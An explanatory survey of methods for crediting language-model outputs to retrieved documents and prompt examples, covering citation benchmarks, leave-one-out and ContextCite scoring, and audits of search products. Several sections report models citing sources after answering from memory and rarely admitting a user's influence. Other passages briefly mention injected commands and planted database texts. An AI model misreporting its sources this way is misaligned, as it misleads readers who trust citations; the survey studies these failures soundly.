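# Attributing generated text to retrieved documents and prompt examples

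## What a model is given when it is used, and what it means to credit it

Attribution means tracing text generated by a language model back to the data behind it. Some of that data reaches the model only when it is used, as when a search component fetches a few documents for a question or a developer pastes worked examples into the instructions. This deployment-time data is easier to credit than training data, which set the model's parameters beforehand, because someone can list it, read it and remove parts of it. Researchers still disagree about what credit for it should consist of. A document may support a sentence without having caused the model to write it, and the reverse is also possible.

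### How supplied text enters the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. From all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a special end marker comes up. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write *C* for the supplied data (the context), *Q* for the question and *R* for the response, made up of tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. The probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

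$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

*C* appears in every factor, so a document can raise or lower the probability of any token directly, or indirectly by changing an earlier token on which it depends. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) calls the single step a next-token predictor and the generator that results from running it repeatedly its rollout. Because the sampling is random, the same question and documents can yield different answers. Credit may therefore concern either the text that was generated or the whole distribution of texts that could have been.

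Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fills *C* by search. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced it under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. They also turned each question into a vector, and the retriever picked the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with it. The generator then made a prediction from each passage, and the system averaged the predictions, weighting each by the probability the retriever assigned to its passage.

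Those weights were early evidence that a document can contribute unevenly to a text. When the system wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, the passage naming the novel had a high weight at the word "Sun", but the weights evened out immediately afterwards. A comparable model given only the opening words and no documents also completed the title, which suggests that the generator could finish it from parametric memory (what a model can reproduce from its parameters alone).

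Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, describe the pipeline that has since become typical. The operator splits documents into chunks and stores a vector for each. At query time the system finds the nearest chunks, often re-ranks them with a slower, more accurate model, and places the best few (three to five, say) in the language model's input next to the question. The operator can update the database without retraining anything. But Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that a standard RAG system needs an extra mechanism before it can refer a reader to its documents.

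The other route is the prompt. Many applications use a system prompt, which the developer writes once and which precedes every user's question. It may include worked examples, such as a few English sentences with their French translations, so that the model will translate the next sentence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) called this in-context learning. The model picks up a task from examples in its input, and its parameters don't change. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3, the model in that paper, scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The examples evidently helped, even though they were there to show the task and not to supply the answers. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that results also vary with the choice and order of examples.

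Brown and colleagues describe training as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner one, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) still describes them that way. The outer loop adjusts the parameters over a broad range of tasks, while the inner loop runs when the model is used, with the parameters fixed. This makes it much harder to assign credit to a training text than to a supplied document. Any effect a training text has is on parameters that a vast number of other texts also shaped, and the direct way to isolate that effect is to train a second model without the text. Testing a supplied document requires only deleting it from the input and running the same model again. Cohen and Zhang chose deployment-time data for a related reason, which is that it lets them assign credit for an individual output rather than for the model as a whole. They acknowledge that training data then gets no credit.

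### A question and three documents

One small case will serve from here on. No such bridge exists, so no model can have picked up its opening date in training.

The question is: *When did the Ostley Bridge open?* The retriever returns three documents.

| Document | Text | Part in the case |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Ostley Bridge opened to traffic in October 1931. | decisive |
| B | Work on the Ostley Bridge began in 1928 and ended in 1931. | overlapping |
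| C | Ostley's covered market trades on Thursdays. | irrelevant |

The model answers: *The Ostley Bridge opened in 1931.*

Document A answers the question. A careful reader could guess the year from Document B but couldn't be sure, because a bridge may open some time after it is finished. Document C was retrieved because it shares a place name with the question, which is a common reason for irrelevant passages to appear in search results.

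### Items, scores and credit sets

An item is one unit that can receive credit. Here each document is an item, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow an item to be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word, and they mostly use sentences. The field generally uses larger items. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of studies cite whole documents and 40% cite paragraphs, while 12% cite sentences and 2% cite tokens. Larger items are convenient but less precise, since crediting document B does not show which of its two dates mattered.

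Retrieved documents and worked examples have natural boundaries, but Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that other prompts do not, so someone has to decide how to divide them. Their example is a prompt that asks about lunar phases and eclipses and requests an explanation as if to a five-year-old. They treat the questions as one item and the request about style as the other.

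The response also needs to be divided. A sentence saying that Barack Obama was president in 2010 and a father of two makes two claims, and a document may be relevant to only one of them. Most methods can therefore attribute a chosen part of the response, such as a clause, as well as the whole.

An attribution score is a number that expresses how much an item matters to the chosen stretch of text. A credit set only lists the items that the system credits for one output. Worledge and colleagues use a cutoff to turn scores into a credit set. If a method gives document A a score of 0.7, document B 0.2 and document C zero, a cutoff of 0.5 produces a set containing only A, while a cutoff of 0.1 produces a set containing A and B. The scores are the same in both cases, so anyone who publishes a credit set obtained this way has also chosen a cutoff. The scores cannot be recovered from the set, because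 a set containing A and B does not show that A scored more than three times as high as B.

Cohen and Zhang note that academic writing and intellectual property law both treat credit as yes-or-no, and they expect this to be an easier target than computing each item's share. The size of the credited set matters to them because the user may need to obtain a licence for each document, or spend time checking for one. Always crediting every document would avoid omitting a source, but it would be useless.

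### Support and cause

Worledge and colleagues distinguished corroborative from contributive attribution, and most later work relies on this distinction. Corroborative attribution identifies items that support or imply a statement. It depends only on the texts being compared, so the same items would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had produced it. Contributive attribution identifies items that caused this particular model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, but in an appendix they suggested the version that matters here, which is to ask what the model would have written if the item had been missing from its input.

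Corroborative and contributive methods can give different results when a model misreads a document. Suppose the retriever misses document A and returns only B and C, and the model mistakes the date work began for the date the bridge opened, writing "The Ostley Bridge opened in 1928." A corroborative method credits neither document, because neither supports the statement. A contributive method credits document B, because without it the model would have had no reason to write 1928. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar case to argue for contributive methods, which identify the passage that someone needs to reread. The corroborative result is also informative, because the lack of support is a reason to distrust the statement.

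A document can support an answer that the model would have given without it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital and given two documents, one stating that it is Berlin and another praising Berlin's night-life. The model can produce "Berlin" from its parameters and then cite the first document because it happens to agree. That citation is correct, even though the document had no effect on the answer. The model could also cite the night-life document because the word "Berlin" occurs in it, although that document neither supports the answer nor influenced it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

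A low contributive score is ambiguous for the same reason. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, observe that a passage can support the answer and still score close to zero, because the model already has the same information in its parameters, so removing the passage changes nothing. Document C would also score close to zero, and a reader could not distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

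Asking the model what it used would be simpler, but there is little good evidence that its answer would be reliable. When a user's suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of the eleven frontier models tested in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) acknowledged this in only 1 to 31% of cases. These figures apply to retrieved documents only by analogy, but they are reason enough to look for methods that do not depend on the model's own account.

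### What people want credit for

The right kind of attribution depends largely on its purpose. The most familiar purpose is checking what a model says. A reader who gets a date, a dosage or a point of law from a model wants somewhere to look it up, and one or two supporting documents will usually do. Support may not be enough for readers who cannot judge the documents themselves. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) worry about a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. In technical fields like medicine, readers can trust an answer just because it has a citation, even when the model did not get the answer from the cited document.

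Developers want attribution for debugging, so they care about what caused an answer. They need to know which passage the model misread, or whether somebody planted a text in the database to steer the answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply their scores to both problems. They also use them to trim the context to the passages that matter, which improved answers on several question-answering tests.

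Credit also matters to the people who wrote the documents. In *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) point to licences such as CC-BY, which let anyone adapt and redistribute a work if they acknowledge its creator, and to other works that require permission or payment to use. A reader checking a fact loses little if the system omits a fourth confirming source, but an author whose work shaped the answer and who isn't named loses everything that credit was meant to secure. Worledge and colleagues add that compensation needs consistency, because two runs of the same method should not pay different people.

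These needs have led to four views of credit. In the first, an item gets credit when its content supports the statement. In the second, it gets credit to the degree that the text would change without it. In the third, its credit is its share of the answer's value, found by averaging what it adds over all the orders in which the items could arrive. The fourth guarantees that if the system does not credit a document, the output is almost as likely as it would have been without that document.

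## Credit as a citation that supports the statement

On this view, an item gets credit for a statement if it supports that statement. Worledge and colleagues trace the usual test to Hannah Rashkin and co-workers, who ask whether a person would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. "According to document A, the Ostley Bridge opened in 1931" passes, but it would fail with document B or C in place of A, because neither gives an opening date.

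This test is attractive mainly because anyone with the answer and the document can apply it. It does not require the model's parameters or the probabilities it computed, so an outsider can check a commercial system whose operator discloses nothing about how it works. The test also matches what scholars do. A historian may remember a date and then look up a reference for the footnote, as long as the reference supports the date. Readers use the footnote to find the evidence, not to learn how the historian came to know the date. Similarly, a lawyer who drafts a document with a model needs to know that the document complies with local law, and can use a statute to establish this even if the model never received the statute.

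### How citations are made

The simplest way to get citations is to number the documents, put them in the model's input with the question, and add an instruction to cite them. One prompt in *CITECHOICE* (2026), which studies how the presentation of documents affects which of them a model cites, imitates a commercial search product and includes the instruction "Cite every factual sentence with source IDs". The model then writes citation markers one token at a time, like the rest of its text. After "1931", the next token might be a full stop or the bracket that opens a citation. If it is the bracket, the following token determines which document is cited.

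*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for text with citations, and relied on prompting alone to get models to cite. Prompting requires no training, but small models are bad at following instructions to cite. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7 out of 100 for citation quality when prompted, while a version trained on cited answers scored 73.8. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 65.6 when prompted.

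Developers train a model to cite by collecting answers with good citations and adjusting the model's parameters to make such answers more probable. A stronger model often writes these answers. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) also trains its system, Front, with a weaker model's answers as examples of what to avoid.

The remaining method adds citations after the text is finished. The system searches for a passage that supports each statement and attaches the best match. The search may return documents that the model was never given. Citing such a document cannot show how the model produced the answer, but the citation is as good as any other if the only test is whether it supports the statement.

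### Precision and recall

An answer with several citations needs a score, and most researchers use two. Citation recall is the percentage of sentences that their cited passages fully support, and citation precision is the percentage of citations that help to support their sentence, as *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) puts it. In ALCE the judge is a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Researchers usually combine the two scores into their harmonic mean, called F1:

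$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose that the model writes a longer answer about the Ostley Bridge.

| Sentence | Document cited | Does it support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the Ostley Bridge began in 1928. | B | yes |
| The bridge opened in October 1931. | A | yes |
| It was the longest bridge in the county. | C | no |
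| The builders finished in 1931. | none | – |

Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so recall is 1/2. Two of the three citations are good, so precision is 2/3, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the model had left out the bad citation to document C, precision would have risen to 1 while recall stayed at 1/2. A system that cites rarely can therefore have high precision, so the two scores should be reported together.

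If the model writes "The Ostley Bridge opened in 1931" and cites two overlapping documents, A and B, where A alone supports the statement but B alone does not, ALCE counts B as redundant and precision drops to 1/2. *ALiiCE* (2024) objects to this rule because a passage that supports only part of a sentence may still be reasonable to cite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judge cannot detect partial support and gives lower precision than human judges do.

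Recall has the opposite limitation, because it gives no credit for citing a second good source for a sentence that already has one. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds citation thoroughness, which is the share of supporting pairs (a statement and a source that supports it) that the answer cites. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct and there are ten supporting pairs, so its accuracy (the paper's name for precision) is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10.

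### Training on what the model used

Judgments of support cost money, whether they come from people or from a stronger model. SelfCite avoids them by taking its training signal from the model that is learning to cite. Let *r* be a statement, *C* all the supplied text and *E* the part that the model cited. The software computes how probable the same statement would be if *E* were missing, and how probable it would be if *E* were all the model had:

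$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

A large drop means that the model needed the cited text. A high value for hold means that the cited text was enough. The reward is their sum, in which the middle term cancels:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose the model gives "The Ostley Bridge opened in 1931" a probability of 0.9 whenever it has document A, 0.3 when it has B but not A, and 0.01 when it has neither. The reward for citing A alone is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, and the reward for citing B alone is −1.1. Citing both gives log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, because the model is left without the year only when both documents are removed. So the reward is higher when B is cited as well, even though B would count as redundant under ALCE. Adding document C to the citation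 leaves the reward unchanged, so there is little to discourage padding. Chuang and colleagues therefore discard any candidate citation longer than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

The model generates ten citations for each statement, and the software keeps the one with the highest reward and leaves the statement unchanged. The researchers can then train the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones, so that it no longer needs ten attempts. The selected citations tend to be slightly longer, and a model could learn from them merely to cite more, so the researchers padded the shorter originals with random nearby sentences. On one dataset, training raised F1 from 64.1 to 71.5 with the padding but lowered it to 60.5 without it.

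On the full benchmark, F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection, 77.9 with training and 79.1 with both. GPT-4o graded how well the citations supported the statements. A signal about what the model used therefore improved support, which suggests that the text a model uses is often also the text that supports its statements when it has to work from long documents.

*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a bracketed number carries almost no meaning for a language model, since "1" refers to a different document in every prompt. The method replaces the number with a special token whose vector is the average of the vectors for all the tokens in the document. As the model writes, a small classifier predicts whether a citation should come next. If so, the system compares the model's internal state with each document's vector and cites the closest match.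 Training also pushes the model to attend to earlier citations as it continues.

They tested this on Llama3-8B with ALCE's three datasets. ASQA questions need short answers that draw on several passages, ELI5 questions need long explanations, and QAMPARI questions have many correct answers. The table shows citation F1 for the best version of their system.

| Method | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
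| Plain prompting | 57.9 | 34.3 | 14.3 |
| Front | 72.0 | 51.2 | 27.6 |
| C2-Cite | 75.3 | 54.8 | 29.6 |

The average is 53.2, a modest gain over the 50.3 for Front, the best earlier method in the comparison. The document vectors clearly matter, since replacing them with ordinary markers lowered the ASQA score to 48.8. Citing can also make answers less accurate. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained conventionally on cited answers got fewer questions right than one trained on the same answers without the citations. Their own system had the best average correctness, but on QAMPARI it scored 13.8, while plain prompting scored 18.6.

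### Citations in deployed search products

Commercial products have to find the documents they cite, whereas benchmarks supply them. In the largest recent audit, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They then downloaded the cited pages and compared 761,495 citations with their sources. A language model graded each citation on a five-point scale, and its grades agreed well with those of human annotators.

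In 30.6% of cases, the cited page did not support the sentence. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for the best model to 44.9% for the worst, and in most failures the claim appeared nowhere on the page. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, so 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure. Larger models did little better than smaller ones from the same company, though one company's reasoning model failed about half as often as its ordinary model.

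The auditors could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited pages. They regard their failure rates as lower bounds because the missing pages were mostly forums, which are often poor sources. That argument applies to source quality but not obviously to whether a citation supports its statement, since an answer can report a forum post accurately.

A citation can support its statement and still point to a poor source. Seo and colleagues judged 27.1% of citations to come from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question. When they asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

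A smaller audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found similar results. They asked nine public systems 303 questions in August 2025. Citation accuracy was between 40% and 68% for three AI search engines and 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. Their automated judge agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62), so small differences between systems mean little.

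Systems also find sources that they never cite. In the same audit, You.com's deep research mode did not cite 66.3% of the sources it listed. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used search logs to look for uncited pages behind 13,929 answers that 11 search models gave in March and April 2025. It did not check whether citations supported the text. Thirty percent of the answers cited nothing, rising to 92% for Google's Gemini models. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten pages and cited five. The study treats every page in a system's search log as relevant, which probably overstates how many pages some systems should have cited, but the researchers also suspect that OpenAI's logs left out pages its models had read. Answers without citations seem to have become less common since. In the 2026 audit, 7.2% of responses had none, although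 the questions and models were different.

### Answering first and citing afterwards

The main objection to this view is that a model can answer from parametric memory and then cite a document that agrees, as in the example of Germany's capital. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In the 2025 version of their paper, they tried to detect it in Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere developed and trained to cite documents. For each question from a set of real search queries, they gave the model five Wikipedia passages and recorded which passages it cited for which phrases.

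When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included that passage with the others, and asked again. The model gave the same answer and now cited the Nixon passage too.

The model cited the altered passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the passage was a random one like this. The rate was much higher when the model had identified the passage as relevant but not cited it (273 of 476, or 57%) or had cited it for something else (290 of 525, or 55%). These counts include only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

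As a check, the researchers gave the model each altered passage it had cited, on its own. The model reproduced the phrase in only 14 to 21% of cases, compared with 30 to 43% when given passages it had originally cited. Most altered passages therefore probably did not contain the answer. But 30 to 43% is surprisingly low, which suggests that the model's answers were unstable to begin with.

The paper's abstract states that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is how often a phrase planted in a relevant passage led the model to cite the passage, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A passage about *Rocky* that ends with the name of one of its actors also looks much like support. The 12% for random passages is clearer evidence, and it is enough to show that this model sometimes cited a passage just because it contained the right words.

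Van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a question with one document, either relevant ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or not, and measured whether it was more likely to open a citation or end the sentence. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, to see which ones changed these likelihoods.

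An early part of the network detected that the same name, here "Uganda", occurs in both the document and the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, swapping the activation at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation at the answer was not among the most decisive, although one would expect it to carry a trace of the document that supplied the answer. When Van Dort and Heuss amplified by a fifth the components they had found, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on the answers.

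A model that relied only on matching names would have no basis for choosing document A over document B, because both name the Ostley Bridge. The study doesn't establish that models in general work this way, since it covers one small model that had no special training in citation and mostly saw one document at a time. The researchers did not trace how the model arrived at its answers, and they cannot rule out that the same components contribute to both.

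### When support is enough

Defenders of citation can reply that how the model reached its answer doesn't matter to a reader who wants to check a fact. If document A gives October 1931 as the date the bridge opened, the reader has good evidence and doesn't need to know how the model found the date, just as they wouldn't need to know how a historian found it. This seems right for any reader who will open the source and can judge it, including the lawyer with the statute.

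This kind of credit is weaker for readers who trust a citation without opening it, and Seo and colleagues note that users rarely verify the pages an answer cites. Wallat and colleagues suggest that when an answer came from memory, the system should list "model memory" as the source or omit the citation. That would be more honest, but the system would first need a reliable way to detect when an answer came from memory.

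Knowing that a source supports a statement doesn't help with debugging either, as the misread date in the bridge example showed. It is also a poor basis for paying authors, because many pages can support the same statement. A system could cite any page that says Berlin is the capital of Germany, for example. If it paid for whichever page it cited, it would be rewarding a match with the answer, whether or not the page had contributed anything.

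## Credit as the effect of removing an item

Removing a document tests whether the model used it to write a statement. Checking whether the document supports the statement cannot show this. If the document led the model to write the statement, the model should be less likely to write it without the document. If the probability barely changes, the document gets no credit.

Removing an item works like a controlled experiment. The method changes one item, holds the rest fixed, and attributes any difference in the output to that change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage over the citations that models write themselves, which are hard to validate.

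### The leave-one-out score

The most direct version removes one item and leaves everything else in place. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of item *s*ᵢ as

$$\mathrm{LOO}(s_i) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

This is the drop from SelfCite's reward, computed for a single item. *R* is the answer the model gave with all the items present. The software feeds this answer back to the model without the item and records the probability each token would have had. Scoring the same answer both times avoids comparing two texts that might differ only because of random sampling. A score of 0.69 means the item doubled the probability of the answer. A negative score means the item made the answer less likely, as a document that gives a different date might.

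Suppose that the model gives "The Ostley Bridge opened in 1931" these probabilities, and that document C makes no difference:

| Documents in the input | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 3 |
| A only | 0.88 | 2 |
| B only | 0.50 | 0 |
| neither | 0.27 | −1 |

The leave-one-out score is log(0.95/0.50), or 0.64, for document A and log(0.95/0.88), or 0.08, for document B. Document C scores zero. Scoring *n* items takes *n* + 1 runs of the model, so scoring each sentence in a hundred-sentence input takes 101 runs.

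### ContextCite

ContextCite, introduced by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, repeatedly removes many randomly chosen items at once and infers from the results which items mattered.

1. The model answers the question with every item present, and the software keeps this answer.
2. The software draws random subsets of the items, including each item with probability one half. The researchers used between 32 and 256 subsets.
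3. For each subset, the model computes the probability *p* of the original answer.
4. The software converts each probability to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, whereas log-odds can take any value, which makes them easier to predict with a weighted sum.
5. It fits such a sum to the results, and the weights *w* are the attribution scores:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \cdots + w_d v_d$$

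Each *v*ᵢ is 1 if item *i* is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The constant *b* is the prediction for an empty input. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero.

Without a restriction like this, a few dozen measurements could not determine the weights for a long context. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the software used 32 subsets for 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect. The restriction is reasonable as long as answers depend on few items. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability by a factor of at least two, and found that even long contexts usually contained only a handful of relevant sentences.

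The bridge example fits the formula exactly:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1 + 3v_A + 1v_B$$

The sum is 3 with both documents, 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone and −1 with neither, as in the table. Document A gets a weight of 3 and document B a weight of 1, although the LASSO penalty would shrink both weights slightly.

By this measure A matters three times as much as B, but by the leave-one-out score on log-probability it matters eight times as much, even though both scores are computed from the same four probabilities. With document A present, the answer already has a probability of 0.88, so adding document B can raise it only slightly, and the log-odds scale magnifies small differences near 1. Neither scale is wrong, so anyone dividing credit in proportion to the scores must first justify the choice of scale.

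The two methods also measure different things. In this example, document A adds 3 whether or not document B is present. When documents overlap so much that their effects aren't additive, a ContextCite weight reflects an item's average effect over random subsets, while the leave-one-out score reflects only the effect of removing it from the full input.

### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed two tests for any method of this kind. The first, the top-*k* log-probability drop, removes the *k* highest-scoring items and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. In the bridge example, the top-1 drop is 0.64 for a method that ranks document A first and 0.08 for one that mistakenly ranks B first.

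The second test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), originally devised for training data. For each of many random subsets of the items, it adds up the items' scores to predict the probability of the answer. The LDS is the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities. With weights of 3 and 1, the totals for the four rows of the table are 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is the right order, so the LDS is 1. Weights of 100 and 1 would produce the same order and therefore the same LDS. The LDS thus shows whether a method can predict which removals lower the answer's probability more, but it is a weak test of whether the method's scores are in the right proportion.

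In 2024, the researchers applied both tests to Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With only 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. When an attacker had hidden a command in the context, ContextCite gave it the highest score more than 95% of the time.

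Trinh and colleagues repeated the tests with newer models in 2026. The table shows their results on HotpotQA, the dataset of questions that require several documents. AttriBoT is a fast approximation of leave-one-out.

| Model | Top-1 drop, ContextCite | Top-1 drop, AttriBoT | LDS, ContextCite | LDS, AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7 | 23.3 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 92.2 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
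| Qwen3 32B | 26.5 | 27.0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The method that scores best on the top-1 drop varies by model. Exact leave-one-out scores would always do best on this test, because it measures the same thing they do, so AttriBoT's poor result on Llama presumably comes from its approximations. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the LDS, which closely resembles the objective it is fitted to. Trinh and colleagues object that both tests favour methods that, like the tests themselves, rely on removing items. A good result confirms that a method predicts the effects of removal but can't show that removal is the right way to measure credit.

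They therefore also tested whether the model answers correctly, giving it cybersecurity questions with six passages each and measuring how much the passages improved its accuracy. Qwen3 32B kept 57% of that improvement when it had only the passage that ContextCite ranked first, and lost only 7% of it when just that passage was removed. The passage was often enough by itself but rarely necessary, which can happen when the other passages supply the same information. A score based only on removing the passage from the full input would miss most of its value.

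### Making leave-one-out cheaper

AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, combines several shortcuts to make leave-one-out practical for large models. The first is to reuse calculations. A model processes its input from left to right, so deleting the fiftieth sentence doesn't affect what it computed for the first forty-nine. Storing those intermediate results saves about half the computation in theory and made the calculation 1.6 times as fast in practice, with almost no effect on the scores.

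AttriBoT can also work in stages. To score the sentences of a document with ten paragraphs, it might first score each paragraph by removing it, then score only the sentences in the two highest-scoring paragraphs. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between paragraph scores and these sums was 0.97.

The largest speedup comes from scoring with a proxy, a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the answer, and the small one computes how probable that answer is with and without each item. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. In a more careful variant, the small model only selects promising items, and the large one scores them again. Together the shortcuts made attribution more than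 300 times as fast in the best case, and about 30 times as fast as writing the answer. However, a proxy's scores measure how the items affect the small model, so they are evidence about the large model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

These shortcuts come with no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, provide one, and their number of model evaluations doesn't grow with the number of items. Their method fades items out instead of deleting them. Each item has a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (gone), and the weight controls how much attention the model can give it. The measured quantity φ, such as the log-probability of the answer, then changes smoothly with the weights, so a Taylor series around the full input can predict its value when item *i* is gone:

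$$\phi(\text{item } i \text{ gone}) = \phi(\text{all present}) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \text{higher-order terms}$$

A single backward pass gives the first-order term for every item. The higher-order terms would take too long to compute exactly, so the software estimates them by averaging derivatives of the gradient along random directions. The estimates are poor for a few items with large effects, so the software tests those by removing them.

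The method needs on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε evaluations to keep the maximum error proportional to ε. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. The accuracy guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which means the higher-order terms shrink quickly. So far the evidence for stability in real models is one 12-paragraph prompt given to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The terms shrank over the four orders measured, but the researchers call the experiment "extremely minimal" and note that with so few items it may be faster to remove each one in turn.

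### Comparing whole distributions

Leave-one-out looks only at the tokens that the model actually wrote. ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Attributing Response to Context*, also removes one sentence at a time but compares the probabilities of every token the model could have written. At each position in the answer, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the distribution with the sentence and the distribution without it. The divergence averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average. It is zero when they are identical and can't exceed one bit. The score is the total over all positions:

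$$\mathrm{score}(s_i) = \sum_j \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(\cdot \mid C, Q, r_{<j}) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q, r_{<j})\big)$$

When a model answered "A mosquito has two wings" from an encyclopedia passage, the sentence that mentioned "a pair of wings" scored highest, and the divergence was largest at the word "two". Unlike the leave-one-out score, the divergence has no sign. A document with evidence against the answer could therefore score as high as one that led to it, because removing either would change the distribution.

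Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and later on one with 80 billion. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several steps, they report an average accuracy gain of about 10.7% over earlier methods, and that ARC-JSD ran up to three times as fast. The MuSiQue contexts averaged 94 sentences, so ARC-JSD needed about 94 runs with a sentence removed, compared with 256 for ContextCite in its most thorough setting. ContextCite with 32 runs took less computation but was less accurate.

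In this comparison, a method was counted as accurate if its top sentence matched the one that the dataset labels as containing the answer. This measures whether the sentence supports the answer, so if the model had used a different sentence, a method that correctly identified it would have been scored as wrong. The result shows that ARC-JSD is good at finding the evidence for an answer, but it is weaker evidence that the method identifies causes better than its rivals.

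### Reading the model's internals

Some methods try to identify what a model used from its internal calculations. One is MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues introduced in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024). It compares the model's predictions at each token of the answer with all the documents present and with all of them removed, and keeps only the tokens where the difference is large. For each of these, it finds the token the model would have preferred without the documents. It then uses gradients to work out which words in the documents shifted the model's preference from that token to the one that appeared. In the bridge example, MIRAGE would probably trace "1931" to the documents and ignore "The Ostley Bridge", which already appears in the question.

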